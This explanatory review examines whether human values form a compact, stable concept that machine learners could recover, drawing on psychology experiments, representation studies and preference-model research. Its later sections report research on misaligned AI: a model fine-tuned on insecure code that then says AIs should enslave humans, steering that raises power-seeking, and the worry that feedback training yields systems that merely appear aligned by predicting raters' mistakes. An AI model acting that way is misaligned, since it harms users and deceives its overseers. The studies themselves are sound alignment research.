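The best evidence that people share a concept of wanting is how easily they talk about it. Wentworth and Lorell note that babies can learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must have worked out most of the possible meanings before hearing the word. Hardly anyone defines "want" for a child, yet a family can discuss what Grandmother wants for her birthday without misunderstanding. This would be surprising if each person had a different concept.

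However, the members of a family have similar brains and usually a common culture, so their agreement is weak evidence that other kinds of learner would agree. They also need to agree only about ordinary cases. A man on hunger strike craves food, has decided to refuse it, believes that refusing is right and hopes that his protest will succeed. Two people who both understand the word "want" might disagree about what he really wants. Researchers can describe motivation in terms of drives, habits, goals or social roles, and each description may be best at predicting some kinds of behaviour. A learner might use several of these descriptions without having a single concept that corresponds to value.

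In *Human Values ≠ Goodness* (2025), Wentworth distinguishes what people value from "goodness". He thinks people can discover what they value by imagining things and noticing which ones they yearn for. By "goodness" he means whatever people tell each other they should value, which they learn from parents, teachers, religion and books. (Philosophers usually mean what is in fact worth pursuing.) The two overlap, most of all in the love between parents and children or between partners, but they also conflict. In many times and places, people have told gay men that they should not be attracted to men. This mostly failed to change what the men wanted, but made many of them ashamed of it.

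Readers objected that yearning is a poor test. One considers helping sick friends an important value but finds shopping for them merely annoying. This reader distinguishes "What do you value?", which asks what someone finds desirable, from "What are your values?", which asks about principles. Another described a 12-year-old girl who loves a style of clothing copied from older teenagers. Wentworth replied that the style is one of her values if it appeals to her in itself, but not if she only wants to be liked. A third asked about a sadist who enjoys torturing animals. On Wentworth's account, torture is among the sadist's values, though he may have practical reasons to refrain. An accurate concept of what someone values can thus include things that almost everyone else condemns.

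To predict people's behaviour, a learner would need both of Wentworth's concepts, since behaviour depends on what people yearn for and on what others tell them to do. Human writing is full of both. The learner could not tell from the phrase "human values" which concept to use, and there may be other candidates. Wentworth writes that we don't know what human values are, "or even whether they're A Thing at all".

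### Do trained networks converge?

Like Guarini's small network, larger ones represent each input as a point in a space. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, that networks arrange these points in increasingly similar ways as they become more capable, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains that the name comes from the idea that pictures and text are both projections of one underlying reality, which better models approximate more closely.

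Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, repeated the test with 1,024 captioned pictures and 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model. They identified two reasons why larger networks can look more alike than they are. Networks whose spaces have more dimensions score higher by chance on some measures. Networks with more layers also provide more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers usually report only the best match. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the captions among the pictures, reran the whole comparison each time, and counted only similarity beyond what the shuffled captions produced.

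The correction greatly weakened the evidence that the networks' overall arrangements converge. On one standard measure, the correlation between similarity and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. On a measure based on neighbours, it stayed near 0.85. This measure takes the ten pictures nearest to each picture in the vision model and counts how many of their captions are among the ten nearest to that picture's caption in the language model. The overlap would be about 1% by chance. More capable language models therefore match the vision model more closely on which items are close together, but not on how far apart they are.

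You, Jang and colleagues (2026) found in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that the agreement extends beyond close neighbours. They joined all the points in each representation by the shortest possible network of lines, then counted how many pairs were directly linked in both. This overlap also generally rose with capability after the correction. When they required the distances to match as well, agreement weakened and the rise with capability flattened.

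If this pattern held for moral cases, different learners would agree about which acts are alike but differ on how alike they are. In the example of the unpaid taxi driver, a learner that rated the similarity to theft at 0.5 instead of 0.8 would still expect people to condemn the act, but would predict a score of −17 instead of −29. Such differences matter when two considerations conflict and the learner has to weigh them.

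None of these tests was about values, and the networks learned largely from pictures and text that people made, so the results can't show what an alien would learn. They make it somewhat more plausible that different machines trained on human data would group human concerns in similar ways, though looking for values inside language models is a more direct test.

Two networks can also have similar arrangements without representing the same thing. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that measures like these can't solve what philosophers call the disjunction problem. If a creature's inner state occurs both when it sees a horse and when it sees a cow on a dark night, the state might represent horses, or it might represent horses-or-cows-in-the-dark. Similarly, a network's representation of "what people value" might actually represent what people say they value, and the two would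 look the same in any test where people were honest.

### Knowing what people want without caring

A learner can have an accurate concept of human values without sharing them. Con artists, for example, need to know what their victims want, and many know it very well.

In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth gave only a 10–20% chance that further training on human feedback would make a system pursue human values, even if it already had a simple representation of them. People make mistakes and can be fooled when they give feedback. The system could therefore score well by using its existing concept of human values, but it could score better by learning to predict the feedback, mistakes included. Wentworth hoped the feedback would be accurate enough to point to human values but too noisy for the system to learn how people produced it. He acknowledged that feedback meeting both requirements might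 not exist. He thought the most likely failure was a system that learned to look as if it was doing what people wanted.

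## Do a person's values stay the same from one task to another?

A system that learns what people want from their feedback on one task can help them with another only if they want the same things there. If values carry over between situations, as Schwartz holds, someone who puts security first on a questionnaire should also take fewer gambles and buy more insurance, and a single score for how much they value security could help predict all three. Psychologists and economists have tested this idea by measuring the same preference in the same people in more than one way.

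### Choosing, pricing and wording

Suppose someone can choose between an 80% chance of winning $4 and a 20% chance of winning $16. Both bets pay $3.20 on average. A person who prefers the safer bet should also want more money to give it up than to give up the riskier one.

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, tested this in three experiments with 261 male undergraduates, who chose between pairs of bets and later priced each bet separately. Those who had chosen the safer bet often put a higher price on the other bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic think people set a price by starting with the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards, so the prize influences prices more than it influences choices. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, they report the same reversals among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino.

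Careless mistakes would also produce some reversals, but these should occur in both directions. *Attentional shifts and preference reversals* (2021) reports that often more than half of the people who choose the safer bet price the other one higher, which is a higher rate than random pricing would produce. The opposite reversal is much less common.

Errors could still be lopsided, because nobody would price the safer bet above $4, but a careless price for the other could be anything up to $16. When economists asked people to state a bet's worth as a probability instead of an amount of money, this change and random variation in choices could together account for the reversals. Kim and Hoffman, in *Pre-Play Learning and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, also reduced the usual reversals by letting people watch the bets being played before they decided, though these reversals remained more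 common than the opposite kind.

Wording can change preferences too. In 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students how to fight a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. In one group, 72% preferred saving 200 people for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. Another group read the same options described as deaths, and only 22% preferred 400 certain deaths to a one-in-three chance that nobody would die. A replication with 36 samples, published in 2014, found the same effect at about half the size.

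Slovic and others concluded that people often construct a preference when asked for one, using whatever the question brings to mind, rather than reporting one they already had. If so, there may be no fact about which bet a person preferred before the experiment.

This is easier to believe about some preferences than others. The options in these experiments had similar average payoffs, so a small influence could change which one people preferred. Alós–Ferrer, Granić and colleagues (2015), in *Preference Reversals*, found that people took longer over choices that ended in a reversal, as they might if they had no strong preference. A strong preference, such as a parent's for a child's safety over $16, would be very unlikely to reverse just because the task changed from choosing to pricing.

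### Thirty-nine measures of risk-taking

Attitudes to risk are only a small part of what people value, but they make a good test case because researchers measure them in so many ways. In *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) gave 39 measures to 1,507 adults aged 20 to 36 in Basel and Berlin. In 22 of them, people described themselves, for example by saying whether they were generally willing to take risks. Eight covered habits such as smoking and gambling. The other nine came from behavioural tasks, such as pumping up a virtual balloon that earns more as it grows but may burst. Most of these tasks had real money at stake. Six months later, 109 of the participants repeated all the measures.

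| Kind of measure | Average correlation with others of the same kind | Average correlation with itself six months later |
|---|---|---|
| Self-descriptions | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| Habits | 0.18 | 0.65 |
| Behavioural tasks | 0.08 | 0.46 |

People's self-descriptions hardly matched what they did in the tasks, with an average correlation of 0.06. Frey and colleagues did find a general factor, which accounted for about 19% of the variance in the 39 measures. People's scores on it were very stable, with a correlation of 0.85 over six months, but it explained little or none of their behavior in the tasks.

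Unreliable measures cannot agree closely even when they measure the same thing:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

Reliability means how closely a measure's results match when it is repeated. If two tasks each have a reliability of 0.46 and their correlation is 0.08, correcting for unreliability raises the correlation to about 0.17, which is still very low. Frey and colleagues corrected every pair of measures this way, and the gap between tasks and self-descriptions remained.

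In *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) combined 358 measures of risk preference from 579,114 people. Pairs of measures correlated at 0.17 on average. The average was 0.41 between self-descriptions and 0.20 between tasks, but only about 0.1 or less between measures of different kinds. Differences in reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in how well pairs of measures agreed, so Bagaïni and colleagues doubt that noise is the main reason for the weak agreement.

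Noise may matter a great deal for the tasks, however. Bagaïni and colleagues estimate the tasks' reliability at only 0.25, and correcting for that raises a correlation of 0.20 to 0.80. This result is very rough, because the average reliability and the average correlation come from different sets of measures. It is also much higher than the 0.17 from Basel and Berlin, perhaps because nearly all of Bagaïni's tasks were about money while Frey's were more varied. The same correction raises the correlation between tasks and self-descriptions only from 0.1 to about 0.26, so noise can't explain most of that gap.

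Tasks may also measure something other than attitudes to risk. *The link between cognitive abilities and risk preference depends on measurement* (Olschewski, Rieskamp and Hertwig, 2023) found that people with better memory and numeracy described themselves as slightly more willing to take risks. In behavioural tasks, the link between these abilities and risk-taking averaged zero but varied widely with how the task was designed.

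### Mice and electric shocks

Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, compared what people say about a moral dilemma with what they do. Students first read ten imaginary dilemmas like the runaway trolley problem and rated, from 1 to 5, how appropriate it was to sacrifice a victim for the greater good. One to two weeks later, 192 of them came to a laboratory and saw five mice in one cage and one in another. An experimenter told them that the five mice would get a very painful shock in 20 seconds unless they pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. No mouse actually got a shock. Another 83 students only read about this situation.

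In the laboratory, 84% of students pressed the button, but only 66% of the readers said they would. Among the readers, each extra point of approval for sacrifice in the imaginary dilemmas roughly doubled the odds of saying they would press it (odds ratio 2.14). In the laboratory the odds ratio was 1.35, which could easily be due to chance. Bostyn and colleagues concluded that answers to hypothetical dilemmas are little use for predicting behaviour, though the answers did predict how much the students doubted their decision and how uncomfortable they felt.

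The evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests. Based on the published figures, the true odds ratio in the laboratory could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7 to 2.7, a range that includes 2.14. In *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?* (2019), Bostyn and Roets accept their critics' point that the two odds ratios did not differ significantly, and say the study was too small to test the difference. The students also thought, on average, that the chance of a shock was slightly less than even, although excluding the most sceptical students did not change the results.

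Later studies found that hypothetical answers predict real choices to some extent. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, 794 participants decided whether two people or a third person would get a real, painful electric shock. Answers to hypothetical dilemmas moderately predicted these choices. In *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*, Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest".

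In *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, Dickinson (2026) gave new dilemmas to 301 people who had answered hypothetical trolley dilemmas four to five years earlier. The new ones put other participants' real $1 bonuses at risk. People who had minimised deaths in the hypothetical dilemmas were more likely to minimise lost bonuses in the real ones. This is notable after so long, though losing a dollar is far less serious than dying.

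Participants in the study with human victims faced the same choice twice. About a third changed their decision, mostly to share the pain fairly, and Bostyn reports that the first decision did not predict the second. (If four in five people redirect the shock each time, two unrelated choices will differ about a third of the time.) A learner that recorded only who pressed the button would find no stable preference. But a person who always wants to share burdens fairly would have to change their decision, because one side had already suffered by the second round.

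### Where answers hold steady

Schwartz's values show some of the stability his definition requires. Michele Vecchione and colleagues gave his questionnaire to 270 young Italian adults three times over eight years. Participants who rated a value higher than their peers tended to do so again in later surveys.

Values also predict some behaviour. In 2003, Anat Bardi and Schwartz compared people's values with how often they behaved in ways that express those values, as reported by the people themselves, their partners or their peers. Tradition and stimulation were strongly related to matching behaviour, such as observing holiday customs. The relation was moderate for hedonism, self-direction, universalism and power, and weak for security, conformity, achievement and benevolence. Bardi and Schwartz suggest that social pressure makes people behave in some of these ways whatever their own priorities.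 If so, even an accurate questionnaire measure of benevolence can be a poor predictor of who will help a neighbour.

Hurrying or distracting people doesn't seem to change their moral answers much. *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* reports experiments with more than 1,400 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States, in which neither time pressure nor a distracting mental task affected judgements about trolley dilemmas or gifts to charity. In *Moral trade‐offs reveal foundational representations that predict unique variance in political attitudes*, people's rapid choices between moral concerns matched their questionnaire answers, and neither distraction nor alcohol changed this.

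In *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022) tested whether people's moral trade-offs fit a single ranking. Their 1,745 participants judged how a country should end a war it was certain to win. Bombing civilians would shorten the war and save a larger number of soldiers. Participants answered 21 versions with different numbers at risk, and could usually choose a compromise.

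Suppose someone would rather spare 2 million civilians and save 2 million soldiers than spare 1 million and save 4 million. In another version, the same person would rather spare 1 million and save 4 million than spare 2 million and save 3 million. These choices are inconsistent because no ranking allows both. The option rejected in the second version spares as many civilians as the option chosen in the first, and saves 1 million more soldiers. A participant could make up to 152 such inconsistencies, including those that involve longer chains of choices, and someone answering at random typically made 61.

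When both the civilians and the soldiers were unwilling participants in the war, 71% of people made no violations. Some of them gave the same extreme answer every time, which cannot produce a violation. But even among those who chose compromises, 59% made none.

Participants changed their answers when the story changed. Each person judged a second set of 21 cases in which either the civilians had supported the war or the soldiers had volunteered. Guzmán and colleagues fitted a formula to the average answers, which with one parameter rounded is

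rightness = √(w × civilians spared) + √((1 − w) × soldiers saved)

where w is the weight on civilians. The table applies it to a case where 6 million soldiers are at risk and each civilian death saves two of them.

| | Weight on civilians | Civilians spared, of 3 million | Soldiers saved, of 6 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians supported the war | 0.49 | 1.0 million | 4.1 million |
| Neither group was willing | 0.61 | 1.3 million | 3.4 million |
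| Soldiers volunteered | 0.80 | 2.0 million | 2.0 million |

The changes followed the principle that people who take part willingly should bear more of the harm. Of all participants, 69% never gave an answer that violated it, compared with fewer than 1% of simulated people who responded to the numbers as participants did on average but were otherwise random. But the results are about imaginary deaths in one kind of dilemma, so they don't show that the same person would weigh lives this way in a hospital.

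### Noise, situations or construction

A person's answers may differ between tasks because the measurements are noisy, because stable values apply differently to different situations, or because the person has no stable values behind the answers. Researchers could collect data to tell these explanations apart.

If people's values are stable but each measurement is noisy, their average results on different tasks should agree better when they repeat each task many times. Averaging nine repetitions would raise a task's reliability from 0.25 to 0.75 if the errors were independent. If the averages still disagreed, noise would not be the explanation.

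If people apply the same values in different situations, a researcher who has measured those values should be able to predict how their behaviour will change. For example, participants who care most about fairness should be the ones who switch in the second round of shocks. The researcher has to make this prediction before seeing the second-round decisions.

If people construct their preferences on the spot, details they consider irrelevant should keep changing their answers, even after practice and even when one option is clearly better. A framing effect alone is not enough to show that people do this, since wording could also bias the answers of someone with stable values.

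People who answer consistently may still construct their values during each task. Guzmán and colleagues themselves propose that the mind builds a ranking for each dilemma, which then fades. On their account, the process that builds the rankings is what lasts, so a description of someone's values would have to describe that process.

So far, each explanation fits some of the evidence. Noise may explain much of the disagreement among money tasks, and a concern for fairness explains many of the switched decisions about shocks. The idea that people construct their preferences as they choose is most plausible for choices between bets of nearly equal value. The gap between how people describe their attitude to risk and what they do in the laboratory is still hard to explain, because it persists after correcting for noise and nobody has a rule that predicts it.

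### A separate entry for each context

Recording a person's attitude to risk on an eight-point scale takes three bits. If the attitude were the same in every task, those three bits would cover all 39 of Frey's measures. Recording it separately for each measure would take 117 bits.

Knowing one entry would hardly reduce the number of bits needed to describe the others. If two scores are normally distributed with a correlation of r, knowing one reduces the bits needed for the other by −½ log₂(1 − r²). The reduction is about 0.02 bits at Bagaïni's average correlation of 0.17, compared with 0.92 bits at a correlation of 0.85. But some of the 117 bits would only record noise, and a description meant for prediction can leave those out.

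Different people may also vary between contexts in similar ways. Frey (2022), in *Typology of Risk Preference*, found that four basic risk profiles could describe 66% of the participants in one sample. Once a learner has the four profiles, two bits are enough to specify which one fits a participant in that 66%.

A rule for how context changes a value can save far more. Suppose that ten yes/no features of a situation, such as whether the victims volunteered, affect how much weight someone gives to another person's welfare. These features produce 1,024 possible contexts, and storing a separate three-bit weight for each would take 3,072 bits. If each feature instead raises or lowers the weight by a fixed amount, a starting weight and ten adjustments are enough, and they take only 33 bits at the same precision. A learner could then work out the weight in a context it had never observed, as the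 observer in the village did with the ladders.

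## What have machine-learning models recovered from human text and choices?

A learner can work out ten adjustments for context only if it knows which ten features matter, and in most of the examples so far, people supplied those features. Large language models get no such list. They learn to predict enormous amounts of human writing, and companies then train them further on people's choices between answers. Researchers can test how compactly the trained models represent values, whether the same representation works for people in different cultures, and whether values learned on one task affect what a model does on another.

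### Ten values as ten directions

As a language model writes, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every word. Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, searched these activations for Schwartz's ten values. They gave several models 26,334 questions that users had asked chatbots. Another model sorted the answers into those that expressed a given value, such as security, and those that did not. The difference between the two groups' average activations gave a direction for that value. Han and colleagues did this once with no special instructions and once with an instruction to prioritise the value, then calculated the axis that the two directions had most in common.

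In one of the models, each of the ten shared axes is a direction described by 3,584 numbers, but two components explained 72.5% of the variance among the axes. For ten unrelated directions, two components would explain only about 22%, because the variance would be spread roughly evenly over nine components. When plotted on the two components, Schwartz's four broad groups of values lay roughly where his circle puts them (an R² of 0.6 to 0.7, where 1 is a perfect match). The ten individual values also matched the circle better than chance. However, the 72.5% measures only how the values are arranged relative to one another and doesn't cover what each value means.

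The directions also affect what the model writes. Adding a value's direction to the activations raised the model's score for that value on the six-point scale of Schwartz's questionnaire. The directions that Han and colleagues found in English text without special instructions raised scores by an average of 1.86 points in English, and by between 1.29 and 2.13 points in Chinese, Spanish, French and Korean. This shows that the representation doesn't depend on English words, but a translated questionnaire can't show whether the representation fits the values of people in China or Korea.

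### Did the models find the circle or read about it?

Psychologists have written about Schwartz's theory for more than thirty years, so the models' training data almost certainly included descriptions of it. Han and colleagues also chose Schwartz's ten values in advance, put their definitions into the instructions and used them to sort the answers. A model that had memorised a textbook summary might produce a similar map. The answers written without special instructions are evidence against simple recall, but Han and colleagues sorted those into Schwartz's categories too.

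The circle could also come from the way people write. Ambition and wealth often appear in the same passages, as do tradition and obedience, and a model that tracks which topics appear together would place each pair close together. That would be a real pattern in human writing, but it may not match which values the same person tends to hold.

A better test would start without Schwartz's list. *Growth First, Care Second?* (Chen, Choi and colleagues, 2026) used 5,728 dilemmas from four Reddit advice forums. The language model GPT-4o labelled each option with the main value behind it, yielding 2,288 different values. A program then grouped similar values into 175 clusters, those into 33, and those into four: exploration and growth, security and stability, achievement and impact, and benevolence and connection. These four closely resemble the broad groups on Schwartz's circle.

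But the researchers had set the number of top-level groups at four, and GPT-4o, which was probably trained on Schwartz's work, named both the values and the clusters. To check the result, two of the researchers sorted 458 of the values into the four groups themselves. They agreed on 92.4% of them, and where they agreed, the program's choice nearly always matched theirs. Four groups are therefore enough to sort these values, but five or six might have worked equally well. Training a model on text that excludes research on the psychology of values would be a stronger test of whether Schwartz's circle can be recovered from human text.

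### A few weights for each person

Companies usually combine everyone's choices to train a single reward model, a program that scores answers by how much people will like them. Low-rank reward models instead give each person their own scores, built from a few components that everyone shares:

sᵢ(a) = wᵢ₁r₁(a) + wᵢ₂r₂(a) + … + wᵢ_B r_B(a)

Here r₁(a) is answer a's score on the first component, wᵢ₁ is how much person i cares about that component, and B is the number of components. The probability that the person prefers answer a to answer b is

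1 / (1 + exp(sᵢ(b) − sᵢ(a)))

This is the same assumption of noisy rationality as in the example of the two fruits.

Suppose one component measures detail and another measures warmth. Answer a scores 3 for detail and 1 for warmth, and answer b scores 1 and 2. Someone with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 gives the answers totals of 2.6 and 1.2, so they have an 80% chance of preferring a. Someone with weights of 0.1 and 0.9 has a 33% chance of preferring a. The model learns the components from people's choices, without anyone having to name them. After that, a few numbers are enough to describe a new person.

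*PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) tested an early version, in which each person's ideal answer is a mixture of a few prototypes and people prefer whichever answer is closer to their ideal. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tested the weighted sum above on ratings of summaries of Reddit posts and on PRISM, a collection of conversations in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated chatbots' answers. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used 550,000 comparisons to calculate the main directions in which the activations for preferred and rejected answers differed. It tested how well weighted combinations of these directions could pick out qualities such as humour and scientific rigour, not how well they could predict individual people's choices.

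| Method | Components | What it predicted | Accuracy with one score for everyone | Accuracy with adjusted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAL | 5 | New choices by summary raters it had trained on | 59.3% | 59.7% |
| LoRe | between 2 and 50 | Choices by 20 new summary raters | 64.3% | 66.7% |
| LoRe | between 2 and 50 | Choices by 643 new PRISM participants | 61.0% | 71.0% |
| Principal components | 100 | Which answer better showed one of five qualities | 71.4% | 90.0% |

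On the summary data, PAL gained almost nothing from modeling differences between people, although it worked well on artificial data with several distinct groups. PAL's developers attribute this to the summary data. The raters had to follow strict instructions about what made a summary good, and the company that collected the data kept only raters who usually agreed with its own researchers. Preferences can therefore look compact because the collection process removed most of the disagreement.

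LoRe's result on PRISM is the most impressive because it had fewer than four examples from each new person. It predicted their choices as accurately as those of the people it had learned the components from. Guessing would give 50% accuracy, and people's own inconsistency makes 100% impossible, though nobody knows the highest possible accuracy. Bose and colleagues chose the number of components that worked best on choices they had set aside, but they don't report that number, so the result doesn't show how few components are enough.

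The principal components gained more, but much of the gain came from having many directions to combine. A hundred random directions reached 84.8% on the same test. With a larger underlying model, the principal components reached 93.1%, compared with 87.5% for the better of two sets of random directions and 84.4% for the single score. Luo and colleagues found that using more than about 100 components brought no further improvement.

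The number of components that works best need not match the number of ways people differ. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) simulated people who each liked or disliked 13 features of an answer, such as its length or the number of adverbs. Their method learned 32 components without being given the 13 features. Given ten choices by a new simulated person, it predicted that person's other choices correctly about 70% of the time. Ten choices supply at most ten bits of information, but 13 independent likes and dislikes take 13 bits to specify if every combination is equally likely, so no method could have identified all of these people exactly.

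Barreto and colleagues also calculated that, for a fixed total number of comparisons, a developer gets the lowest bound on the error by collecting each one from a different person. If the number of raters is fixed, some uncertainty about how other people will choose remains no matter how many comparisons each rater makes.

If LoRe used ten components, it would need ten weights for each person and 40,960 numbers for the components themselves. Both depend on a large existing reward model that first converts every answer into 4,096 numbers. A person's preferences are therefore compact only in the sense of conditional description length, given that model.

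### Liking an answer

It is also unclear how far these weights describe values. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort the comments in which PRISM participants explained their preferences in conversations about values or controversial topics. Only 11.4% of the comments mentioned agreement with the answer's values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness and 29.5% factual accuracy. Even for the quarter of answer pairs that differed most in the values they expressed, only 10.4% of the comments mentioned values.

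Much of what LoRe learned from PRISM could be that some people like longer answers or a more cautious tone. Some of it may still reflect values, since people don't always report their real reasons and may call an answer helpful because it fits their values. Nobody has tested whether the weights LoRe learned can predict someone's view of euthanasia.

### Using one culture's data for another

Yao and colleagues collected the Re³Culture dataset to find out what kind of evidence developers need about a culture's values. They recruited more than 700 people, over 150 each from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Participants filled in questionnaires about their values. They also chose situations they considered realistic, important and distinctive of their culture, ranked the values that mattered in each one and wrote how they would respond. The dataset has more than 6,000 such responses.

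When the researchers used one culture's answers to estimate another's values, the estimates were less accurate than those from a small random sample of the second culture. Japanese answers are therefore a poor substitute for South Korean ones, even though the two countries share a Confucian history. Estimates based on a single age group, sex, region or ethnic group were also less accurate than those from random samples. On the researchers' measure, such groups within a culture differed by an average of 0.306, not much less than the 0.354 between cultures. The gap between cultures might be larger in a study that included countries outside Asia.

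Some developers ask a language model to play members of a culture instead of recruiting people. In Re³Culture, models told to do this came closer to people's real answers than models without the instruction, but still did worse than small random samples of real people. Their answers varied too little and were closer to those of adults under 45 than those of older people. They also tended to match what participants thought their community expected more closely than what participants themselves valued. Human writing may contain more about community expectations, which are close to what Wentworth calls "goodness".

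### Questionnaires and real situations

Re³Culture also found that a general questionnaire barely predicts how a person ranks values in a particular situation. Yao and colleagues took pairs of values that a participant had ranked one above the other in a situation and checked whether that person's questionnaire gave the same order. It did about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At that rate, knowing someone's questionnaire answers shortens a record of their rankings by about one bit for every 400 pairs.

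Some of this weakness may be noise, since the questionnaire has only 21 items for ten values and a language model translated the values people named in each situation into Schwartz's categories. But priorities also changed with the topic. Participants gave conformity more weight than self-direction in questions about law, rights and social justice (0.201 against 0.153), but much less in questions about their own life choices (0.115 against 0.361). A single ranking for each person or culture can't reproduce this reversal, though a ranking for each topic could. Priorities were most alike among people from the same culture considering the same topic, which suggests that rankings by topic would be partly reusable.

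Verdicts alone can hide these differences. One participant in Singapore and one in China both wanted media companies held responsible for spreading misinformation, but the first stressed accuracy and the second stressed public safety and social order. A model trained only on their verdicts could not predict how each would judge a true report that might cause panic.

### Finding the value that matters

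Even a model with an accurate description of someone's values has to work out which part of it applies to a given question. Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested six models on this task in *EVALUESTEER*. They created 288 imaginary users by combining real answers to the World Values Survey with preferences about writing style, such as short or warm answers. For each question, the model had to choose which of two answers a user would prefer.

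When the researchers supplied only the relevant facts about the user, the best models were right more than 99% of the time. With the full profile, which included about 200 statements about the user's values, even the best model was right less than 75% of the time. When the user's values favoured one answer and their style preferences favoured the other, the models tended to choose the answer in the preferred style.

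The 99% is partly a result of the design, because the researchers kept only pairs of answers that GPT-4.1 had judged perfectly when it saw just the relevant facts. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may search a profile better. But the questions and answers were the same under both conditions, and the full profile added only the difficulty of finding the relevant facts. A description of someone's values can therefore be complete and in plain English but still hard to use, which is a practical reason to prefer a shorter one.

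### The values models express

Without a profile, the models in EVALUESTEER leaned towards secular answers. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found something similar on a much larger scale. It asked each of 106 models 150,000 questions, converted their answers and those of about 95,000 World Values Survey respondents into scores for Schwartz's ten values, and compared the scores.

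Most of the models clustered tightly at or beyond the edge of the human range. Most were further from the country they most resembled than the two most different countries were from each other (0.484 on the researchers' measure). Eleven of 21 representative models varied less in their answers than the people of any country. Many models were closest to a type of person who gives high scores to stimulation, power and self-direction, a type that makes up about 10.5% of respondents.

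These distances depend on how Zhang and colleagues converted survey answers into Schwartz's values, and repeated answers from one model are not equivalent to answers from many people. However, the Reddit study found a somewhat similar pattern. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini-2.5-Flash all favoured exploration and growth over benevolence and connection, whichever forum the dilemmas came from.

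A model that expresses a narrow range of values can still predict the preferences of people who hold other values. The models in EVALUESTEER leaned towards secular answers, but the best of them predicted a religious user's preferences almost perfectly when given the relevant facts. The comparison with survey respondents therefore gives evidence about how models act by default, while EVALUESTEER and the work on low-rank reward models test how well models can predict what other people want.

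### From knowing to acting

Han and colleagues found that a model's internal direction for a value it expresses by default overlaps with its direction for the same value when instructed to prioritise it. Removing the overlap reduced the first direction's effect on the English questionnaire from 1.86 points to 0.23, but the second's only from 2.44 to 1.31. So when a model expresses a value by default, it seems to rely largely on a representation that it also uses when following such an instruction. Changing that representation can also change the model's behaviour. On the MACHIAVELLI behaviour test, adding the direction for power increased power-seeking, while adding the one for benevolence reduced it.

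Training can have similarly wide effects. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws without telling the user. The trained model gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as that AIs should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, it gave harmful answers about 20% of the time, and the original model never did. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class. The code was the same, so the model must have learned something from the apparent intention behind it.

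One explanation is that the model already represented harmful intent in a way that affected many kinds of behaviour, and the training strengthened this representation. This would fit the idea that a few shared features guide conduct across tasks, but this feature would be very general. The result gives no reason to think the model represents loyalty or fairness as simply. Most of the model's answers to the selected questions were also still harmless.

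Good conduct can also spread beyond the training task. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) worked with older versions of Anthropic's model Claude. When they trained one to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, its own misconduct in a test with fictional dilemmas fell almost to zero. It also helped to train models on stories about AIs that behave well and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should act and why. Training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its test score but not its results in separate audits.

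This lends some support to Edelman and colleagues' view that a representation of values should include the reasons behind them. A model trained only on examples of correct behaviour in one kind of case can fit them with a rule that covers nothing else. Explanations may exclude some of these narrow rules. Explanations are also longer than verdicts, so the more useful description of values may be the longer one.

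Such wide transfer is far from guaranteed. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A model whose behaviour improves in only one kind of conversation may know just as well what people want in the others, so this finding does not show that its knowledge of human values is narrow.

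These results are compatible because training examples don't determine how broadly a model will generalise from them. Suppose a developer trains a model to admit its mistakes to customers. The model could learn to be honest, to be honest with customers, or to apologise whenever a customer complains. All three would produce the same behaviour in training. To find out which one the model has learned, the developer has to test it in a different situation, such as reporting a mistake to its supervisors that no customer has noticed.
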